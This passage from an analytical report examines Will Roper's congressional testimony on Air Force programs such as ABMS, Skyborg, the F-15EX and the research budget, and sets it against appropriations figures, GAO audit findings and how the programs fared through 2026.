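Norcross, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee's hearing on 10 March 2020, asked why the Air Force's "window of opportunity" was open then, rather than two years earlier or later. Roper said the service should have started a couple of years before. He said China had studied how American forces fought in the Middle East and had prepared counters, and that if the Air Force waited for a war, it would have no time to build anything new. When Norcross asked whether he meant that the risk was lower now, Roper replied that it "will always be less now than waiting."

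This answer would be just as true in any other year, so it supports starting early in general but does not help a member decide how many working aircraft to give up in fiscal 2021.

Hartzler raised one such choice in her opening statement. A year before, Roper and Holmes had told the subcommittee that two-thirds of the F-15C fighters were past their service lives and the Air Force had to replace them quickly with the F-15EX. Now the service had cut its planned F-15EX purchase for fiscal 2021 from 18 aircraft to 12. When Norcross asked about the cut, the generals answered. Nahom said the Air Force had protected the F-35, would keep the total F-15EX purchase steady over the five-year plan, and would still replace the old fighters on time. Holmes said he did not want more aircraft at the expense of weapons and training.

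Roper's only comments on the F-15EX were about its engine. Pratt & Whitney had protested the Air Force's plan to buy the aircraft with the General Electric engine already fitted to Saudi and Qatari F-15s, and he said that a competition would add two to three years. He had proposed a remedy for such delays in 2018, when Rep. Mo Brooks of Alabama complained about meritless protests. A losing bidder can protest first to the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, and then to a claims court, and Roper suggested making it choose one.

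The sharpest exchange about ABMS was with Rep. Don Bacon of Nebraska, who had twice commanded an Air Force squadron. He said the service had cut its ground-surveillance aircraft to help pay for the network, and he thought it was now cutting the Global Hawk and Reaper drones for the same reason. He asked when ABMS would be operational and when commanders would start to receive its data on moving targets.

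Roper began with his comparison to the internet of things. Bacon interrupted to say that the timelines scared him. Roper said that ABMS would already have failed as a traditional program because it was too big and touched too much. The Air Force would instead keep to its four-month cycles, delivering "15 percent slices" that added up. In April it would put the link between the F-22 and F-35 on an attritable drone. Roper said the biggest risk was failing to build ABMS at all, since enemies would then fight at machine speed and American forces would not.

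Roper's answer did not include a date. At one slice per cycle, the work would have taken seven cycles, or about 28 months, but Roper did not offer that calculation or say what the finished network would contain. He could reasonably decline to set one completion date for a network that would keep changing. But Bacon had also asked about one function, tracking moving targets, which existing aircraft already performed. The budget gave a year for the cuts, so it was fair to ask what year the replacement would be ready. Holmes addressed the gap more directly, saying that the older surveillance aircraft were useful in peacetime but could not operate in a war with Russia or China.

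Bacon asked again in writing, saying he had heard a lot about process but little about specific timelines. Roper and Holmes replied jointly that the Air Force had finished a study of the alternatives and sent it to the Pentagon's cost and program analysts on 3 February. Congress would get it in June. Their public reply still gave no date for replacing the aircraft, but they said the service would use the study to develop plans with timelines and could give Bacon a classified briefing.

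Rep. Filemon Vela of Texas asked why the Air Force had cut Reaper production to zero and how it would fill the gap in surveillance. Roper praised the drone's four million flight hours but said that a capable enemy would shoot it down easily. He said the replacement might be a mix of expensive drones that could survive and attritable ones, which are cheap enough to lose, and he expected a major decision in the fiscal 2022 budget. He later added that he wanted to find a cheaper way to do the Reaper's present work. His answers explained the cut well enough, but a plan for filling the gap would have to wait at least another year.

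At the hearings on 10 and 11 March 2020, Bacon was the only member to press Roper on ABMS in person. Nobody asked him about Skyborg, which Cooper mentioned once among projects with "cool names". At those two hearings and the one in March 2018, no member asked Roper whether a person would approve an autonomous weapon's targets or how the Air Force would test an AI pilot's decisions. The closest question came from Langevin, who asked Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, about making policy for new technologies while engineers were still developing them. Griffin asked to answer in writing.

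### The cut to research

Langevin opened the House Armed Services Committee's hearing of 11 March 2020 by asking how the Pentagon could claim to be preparing for the wars of the next two or three decades while requesting less for science and technology than the year before. Roper said in his opening remarks that the Air Force had held its request steady from the previous year's $2.8 billion and had increased its classified research.

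Langevin disputed the description of funding as "steady". Griffin had just said that the Air Force's total had kept pace with inflation, but Langevin told Roper that the request had fallen after inflation and that basic research and advanced technology development were each down by about 8 percent. He asked Roper how this had happened and what it would take to protect long-term research when everyone wanted new equipment quickly.

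Roper did not dispute the figures. He said it had been a tough year and "the innovation voices did not win at budget closeout". He named nuclear modernization, the new Space Force and JADC2 among the competing demands. He shared Langevin's concern that cutting basic research would erode the foundation for later technologies, even though it would not hurt the military today or tomorrow. He said the good news was in the classified work and offered a briefing on it.

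This was unusually frank for a budget witness. It was also awkward for Roper, because some of the competition for research money came from ABMS, a part of JADC2 that he was promoting himself. Two years earlier, Rep. Doug Lamborn of Colorado had asked him how to protect money for risky projects. Roper replied that everyone agreed future capabilities mattered most, "but it is never the most important thing today." He proposed making maintenance and upgrades cheaper and spending the savings on new technology. In 2020 he had no answer when Langevin's last question was how to protect the research budget.

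Rep. Ralph Abraham of Louisiana had invited the witnesses to describe their most important work. In a written reply after the hearing, Roper said that one of the biggest shifts in the fiscal 2021 request was an increase in advanced technology development, one of the two categories that Langevin said had fallen. Roper and Langevin may have used different baselines, or counted programs differently after the Air Force merged some of its research accounts. Roper gave no amount, so it is unclear from his reply which of them was right.

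Roper's broader answer was to use research funded by others. He said that the Pentagon paid for only 20 percent of the country's research and development, and that doing its own share well would not be enough to compete with China. The Air Force had therefore changed how it used the Small Business Innovation Research program, which funds early work by small companies. It now invited companies to propose any promising technology, gave them about $50,000, and helped them find a military use for the technology. At "pitch days" it could sign a contract with a start-up and pay it the same day.

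Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts feared that the Air Force was changing the program on its own and departing from the law's intent, because companies no longer had to respond to a specific need written by the service's experts. Roper said he would keep the old kind of contract for defense companies and add the new kind for commercial ones. He reported more than 1,000 contracts in a year with 700 companies, half of them new to the government. These figures show that the Air Force had become easier to approach, but they do not measure how many of the products reached its forces. Roper did not address whether the changes were consistent with the law.

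Cooper asked all four witnesses to list fields in which American companies did not lead the world. Jette wrote that the Army might not be the best source for such a list. Roper sent a long list, without explanations or rankings, that included applications of artificial intelligence, the computer science behind autonomy, autonomous vehicles and commercial drones.

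## What Congress enacted and funded, and what auditors found

By the end of 2020, Congress had voted more money for cheap drones than the Air Force requested and had created a separate legal route for buying software. It gave ABMS about half of what Roper wanted for fiscal 2021.

### The money

The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The fiscal 2020 figures come from U.S. Congress (2019), the statement explaining that year's defense spending bill, and the fiscal 2021 figures come from the equivalent statement, U.S. Congress' *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2021* (2020). Multi-Domain Command and Control, a related program, became part of ABMS in fiscal 2021.

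| Fiscal year | Item | Requested | Appropriated | Printed reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ABMS | 35.6 | 43.6 | +8.0 for refining requirements and identifying technology |
| 2020 | Multi-Domain Command and Control | 150.9 | 100.9 | −10.0 unjustified growth; −40.0 moved to the operations budget at the Air Force's request |
| 2020 | Attritable aircraft | Within larger lines | 100.0 added | Further development |
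| 2021 | ABMS | 302.3 | 158.8 | −78.5 forward financing; −50.0 unjustified growth; −15.0 poor justification materials |
| 2021 | Attritable aircraft and Skyborg | Within larger lines | 50.0 added | Prototyping to make the demonstrator aircraft operational, and related work |
| 2021 | Autonomous air combat | Within a larger line | 5.0 added | "Program increase" |

More than half of the ABMS cut was for "forward financing", the appropriators' term for money requested before a program needs it. That part was a judgment about timing. The other $65 million, cut for unjustified growth and poor paperwork, is better evidence that Congress doubted the plan. Appropriators also cited forward financing when they took $140 million from the Air Force's next fighter.

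ABMS funding still rose about 10 percent from the $144.5 million that ABMS and Multi-Domain Command and Control together received in fiscal 2020. The Air Force had wanted a much larger increase, to $591 million in fiscal 2022 and $1.1 billion in fiscal 2024, according to Sirota (2020), in *Defense spending bill slashes ABMS budget nearly in half*.

The authorizers, who had heard Roper testify, also wanted a smaller cut in fiscal 2021. Inside Defense reported that the House Armed Services Committee's draft NDAA cut more than $85 million from the request, which would have left about $217 million. Senate appropriators proposed $208.8 million, and the final figure was lower than both. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act* describes NDAA amounts as a historically reliable sign of what Congress thinks of a program.

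Sirota took the final cut as a sign that Roper and the Air Force's leaders had not done enough to court lawmakers. That may be right, but the budget figures cannot show it, because a member can accept the argument for a network and still think the request came too early. The increases are also hard to attribute to Roper. Congress added the $100 million for attritable aircraft nine months after the Valkyrie's first flight, and the flight, the manufacturer or another official may have done more than Roper to persuade it. Some changes did not reflect Congress's judgment of a program. Multi-Domain Command and Control lost $50 million in fiscal 2020, but $40 million of that was a transfer the Air Force had requested. Crediting or blaming Roper's testimony would require more direct evidence, such as a member citing it or a committee changing its position after a hearing.

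Roper told Langevin in March 2020 that advocates of innovation lost the Pentagon's internal budget fight. Congress then raised the Air Force's science and technology funding from the $2.68 billion requested to $3.10 billion, mostly through dozens of additions for particular subjects, such as quantum networks and heat-resistant materials. Many of those additions look like members' own projects. Congress also rejected a proposal to merge many research budget lines into a few large ones, because it would have given the Air Force "unprecedented programmatic and fiscal flexibility". It did accept a new line for the Vanguard projects, which made their funding easier to see, and gave it $147.6 million of the $157.6 million requested.

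### Why lawmakers doubted ABMS

ABMS replaced an aircraft that Congress had expected the Air Force to buy. The service had planned to buy new planes to replace its aging fleet of E-8 JSTARS, which carry a radar that tracks vehicles on the ground. In 2017 it proposed dropping that plan and introduced ABMS as the alternative, as Defense Daily reported. It formally cancelled the new planes in December 2018, arguing that they would not survive against a capable enemy. Lawmakers had given up the aircraft before anyone had designed the ABMS network.

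Congress itself added the $27.9 million for ABMS in fiscal 2019, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Defense Acquisitions* (2020) traces how the project grew. In July 2018 the Pentagon's joint requirements council approved a document that mostly described how to replace AWACS, another radar plane, which tracks aircraft. The Air Force then decided that ABMS had to connect forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. It told Congress this in April 2019 but never formally documented the change. So in early 2020, the only approved requirements described a much smaller project than the one Roper was asking Congress to fund.

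Both Armed Services committees expressed doubts when they wrote the fiscal 2020 NDAA. The House committee complained of "limited programmatic details" and a lack of benchmarks for measuring progress, according to Breaking Defense. The Senate committee found the concept impressive but feared that the network would not be ready before the JSTARS aircraft had to retire. In the final act, Congress ordered the Air Force to supply certain requirements, a development schedule and a list of supporting programs by June 2020. It had required quarterly updates since 2018.

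Roper answered the critics in November 2019 at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. He said his biggest fear was that Congress would not pay for digital systems, because "you can't take a picture of it, right?" He hoped lawmakers would "smile on the Air Force for breaking out of 'Platform Land'", his term for budgeting by individual aircraft and satellite. Program managers would compete for the ABMS money, which would not belong to any single platform, and those who did most to connect their aircraft or satellites to the network would get the first share.

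This was a sensible incentive, because a program manager normally gains little by spending money to benefit someone else's aircraft. But it made the request hard to judge, because the Air Force could not say in advance which equipment the money would change. The committees had asked for benchmarks and a schedule, which a network can have even if it is not a platform.

Roper had also set his own standard for ABMS, telling Defense News in June 2019 that its lines of effort and data architecture should be well defined by the fiscal 2021 budget. The Air Force produced the lines of effort, as 28 development projects, but defined much less clearly what each project had to do.

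In 2020 the committees tried to protect the older aircraft until a replacement existed, the concern Bacon had raised with Roper at a hearing. The tactical air and land forces subcommittee, which had held that hearing, proposed withholding some ABMS money until the Pentagon certified its plans for the Global Hawk drone. It also proposed amending an existing limit on retiring JSTARS (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020). The Senate's bill would have limited retirements of the Global Hawk and the U-2 spy plane and required an analysis of ABMS (Bill Sponsor).

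In December 2020 the appropriators also attached conditions. They told Roper's office to submit an acquisition strategy for ABMS with the next budget, and told the Air Force's chief financial official to certify that the budget fully funded it. They asked for a report on every related program, including dates for the first usable equipment.

### The 2020 audit

Congress ordered GAO's audit in the fiscal 2019 NDAA. From August 2019 to April 2020, the auditors reviewed planning documents and interviewed officials in Roper's office, the combat command and the Pentagon's cost office. They found that ABMS had none of the four parts of what GAO calls a business case: firm requirements, a plan for having the technology ready in time, a cost estimate, and an analysis of whether the service can afford the result. Air Force officials said in December 2019 that they had no overall plan and that one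 would be hard to write while the scope was unclear.

One of the 28 projects, cloudONE, was to store and process data at several levels of classification, but the Air Force's description omitted the amount of storage, the number of users and the speed of transmission. Another was gatewayONE, the device that Roper credited with the first link between an F-22 and an F-35. GAO accepted that the December 2019 exercise had moved some data, but found that the exercise did not directly address the project's purpose, which was to let many platforms communicate through government-owned systems. This finding is consistent with Roper's account of the link, but it means that meeting 26 of 28 exercise objectives was a poor measure of progress toward the network.

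Responsibility was also unclear. Preston Dunlap, the Air Force's chief architect, could choose and pay for ABMS projects, but the program executive officers kept control of their own programs. There was no written rule on whether he could make one of them change a project's goals or timetable to suit ABMS.

The auditors compared ABMS with three earlier networking efforts:

- the Army's Future Combat System, cancelled in 2011;
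- the Joint Tactical Radio System, which the Pentagon had to scale back;
- a military communications satellite program, cancelled in 2009.

In each of these programs, critical technology was not ready when it was needed. The Pentagon's cost office judged ABMS to be larger in scope than any of them and could not conclude that the Air Force would avoid their problems. Air Force officials replied that they would add only mature technology and check progress often. GAO answered that nobody can tell whether technology is mature before deciding which technology to use.

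GAO made four recommendations to Roper's office. It said the chief architect should prepare a plan for maturing the technology, a cost estimate and an affordability analysis, and give Congress quarterly updates on each. Roper's office should also document who had authority over which decisions. The Pentagon agreed to all four, but within a week the Air Force chief of staff said that the audit was out of date and had left out key classified information, according to RallyPoint's *Top Air Force general defends Advanced Battle Management System from critical report*. The Air Force had sent the auditors a draft acquisition plan in March, after seeing a draft of the audit, but the plan did not include overall capabilities, cost or schedule.

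Roper continued to defend the approach at an online event in August 2020. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roper*, he said that ABMS would have no lead contractor to integrate it because it had to behave like the internet. He also said that the general in charge of defending North America had preferred the experimental system to the one he was using. That preference is useful evidence because a commander can know things about a tool that an auditor can't learn from plans, but it concerns only one part of ABMS and doesn't show what the whole would cost.

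Roper and GAO disagreed partly about whether anyone can estimate the cost of something that will keep changing. Roper was right that a fixed estimate in 2020 would soon have been wrong, but GAO had allowed for this by recommending an early estimate and frequent revisions. GAO also had the better argument about timing, because the Air Force planned to retire its radar planes in the 2030s and had no schedule for their replacement.

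### Did section 804 make programs faster?

House members objected in 2019 to the use of section 804 for the B-52's new engines. Roper told Defense News that section 804 put companies under contract a year and a half earlier, and that the Air Force still wrote all the usual documents but did so after awarding the contract. He thought the objections came from a misunderstanding of this. However, documents such as a cost estimate are most useful before the contract is awarded, when canceling costs the least.

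GAO examined the fast acquisition routes in a June 2019 review of the reforms. It found that the Pentagon had not decided what information officials needed before choosing a program for section 804, or how to measure the program's performance afterwards. GAO recommended that it decide both, and the Pentagon agreed. The review did not test whether Roper's savings were real, but anyone testing them would need that information and those performance measures.

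Roper claimed to have cut four or five years from the schedule of the Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon and promised that it would be operational by the end of fiscal 2022. The missile missed that date, and the claimed time savings were lost during development. In March 2023 the Air Force told Congress that it did not plan to buy the missile once prototype testing ended. It has since revived the weapon, and *Department of the Air Force Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Bailey and Tabor, 2026) includes $27 million to fit it to the B-1 bomber.

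The B-52 engines were also still in development in May 2026. One cannot say whether the early start helped without knowing how long the traditional route would have taken. The KC-46's new vision system, which the Air Force was not buying under section 804, shows how late a conventional repair can run. In 2020, Wittman asked Roper about a two-year delay. Bailey and Tabor reported that the redesigned system first flew in November 2025 and should reach crews in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027.

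The Air Force still uses much of Roper's language. Bailey, who was filling Roper's old post, promised to push "authority and accountability closest to the field". But the Pentagon has moved authority over its most important programs further from the field. The B-21, the new intercontinental missile and the F-47 fighter now come under a four-star general who reports to the deputy secretary of defense.

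### Software

Congress created a separate acquisition route for software in section 800 of the fiscal 2020 NDAA, which became law in December 2019. The section required the Pentagon to set up one pathway for applications that run on commercial hardware and another for software embedded in weapons. A program has one year from first committing money to its software to show that the software is usable. The distinction between the two pathways is relevant to the trouble with the B-2's old computers that Roper described two months later.

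The budget change came a year later and was smaller. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress used the fiscal 2021 appropriations act, signed on 27 December 2020, to fund a trial of a new budget category for software. The category, Budget Activity 8, lets a program use one fund to develop, buy and maintain its software. The Army put a cyber-defense program into the trial, and Congress gave the program $56.7 million. The Air Force's research account had no program in the new category, but the Space Force, which is part of the same department, had one for commanding space operations.

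Roper had wanted both changes, or something close to them, since early 2018, and his testimony supported them, but others had started and designed the reform. In the fiscal 2018 NDAA, enacted before he took office, Congress asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technology advisers, to study how the Pentagon bought software. In 2019, the board recommended a new pathway and a single type of funding for software.

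### ABMS and Skyborg after Roper

Roper carried out one of GAO's four recommendations in November 2020, when his office issued a memo dividing responsibility for ABMS among the acquisition chief, the chief architect and a program executive officer. The Rapid Capabilities Office, whose methods he had wanted everyone to copy, was given the program executive officer role.

His successors took much longer to address the other three recommendations. GAO recorded cost estimates for the first two ABMS efforts in June 2021 and April 2022, and for all current efforts by July 2024. The Air Force finished its assessment of the technology in September 2023. Two months later it retired the last JSTARS, so the Senate had been right to worry about the timing. The service at first kept ABMS outside all the usual acquisition routes, but now intends to use section 804 prototyping for later efforts. Each prototype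 must work in an operational setting before another program takes it over.

The National Academies' *Advanced Battle Management System* (2022) reviewed the program because of a concern that successful delivery on a large scale was "challenged and unlikely." GAO's *Battle Management*, a follow-up audit in early 2023, found that the Air Force was acting on the recommendations but had more to do. It also found that the Pentagon was in the early stages of defining JADC2, the larger plan that ABMS was supposed to serve.

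By late 2025, GAO had closed all four recommendations as implemented. On affordability, Air Force officials explained that they would pay only for small steps that fit within each year's budget, and would change course if users preferred something else. This is close to what Roper had argued for, but the Air Force now had cost estimates and written acquisition strategies for the individual efforts, which Congress had requested from him but not received.

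Skyborg's software first flew on a drone in April 2021, three months after Roper left. The Air Force carried the work into the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly beside crewed fighters. That program began as part of the effort to build the next fighter, which Roper had described in 2020 as one of two routes into service. In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first versions, and their prototypes flew in August and October 2025. Kendall expected each aircraft to cost between a quarter and a third as much as an F-35. That is several times the few million dollars that the Air Force had hoped to pay for a Valkyrie, so a commander would have to think harder before risking the new aircraft.
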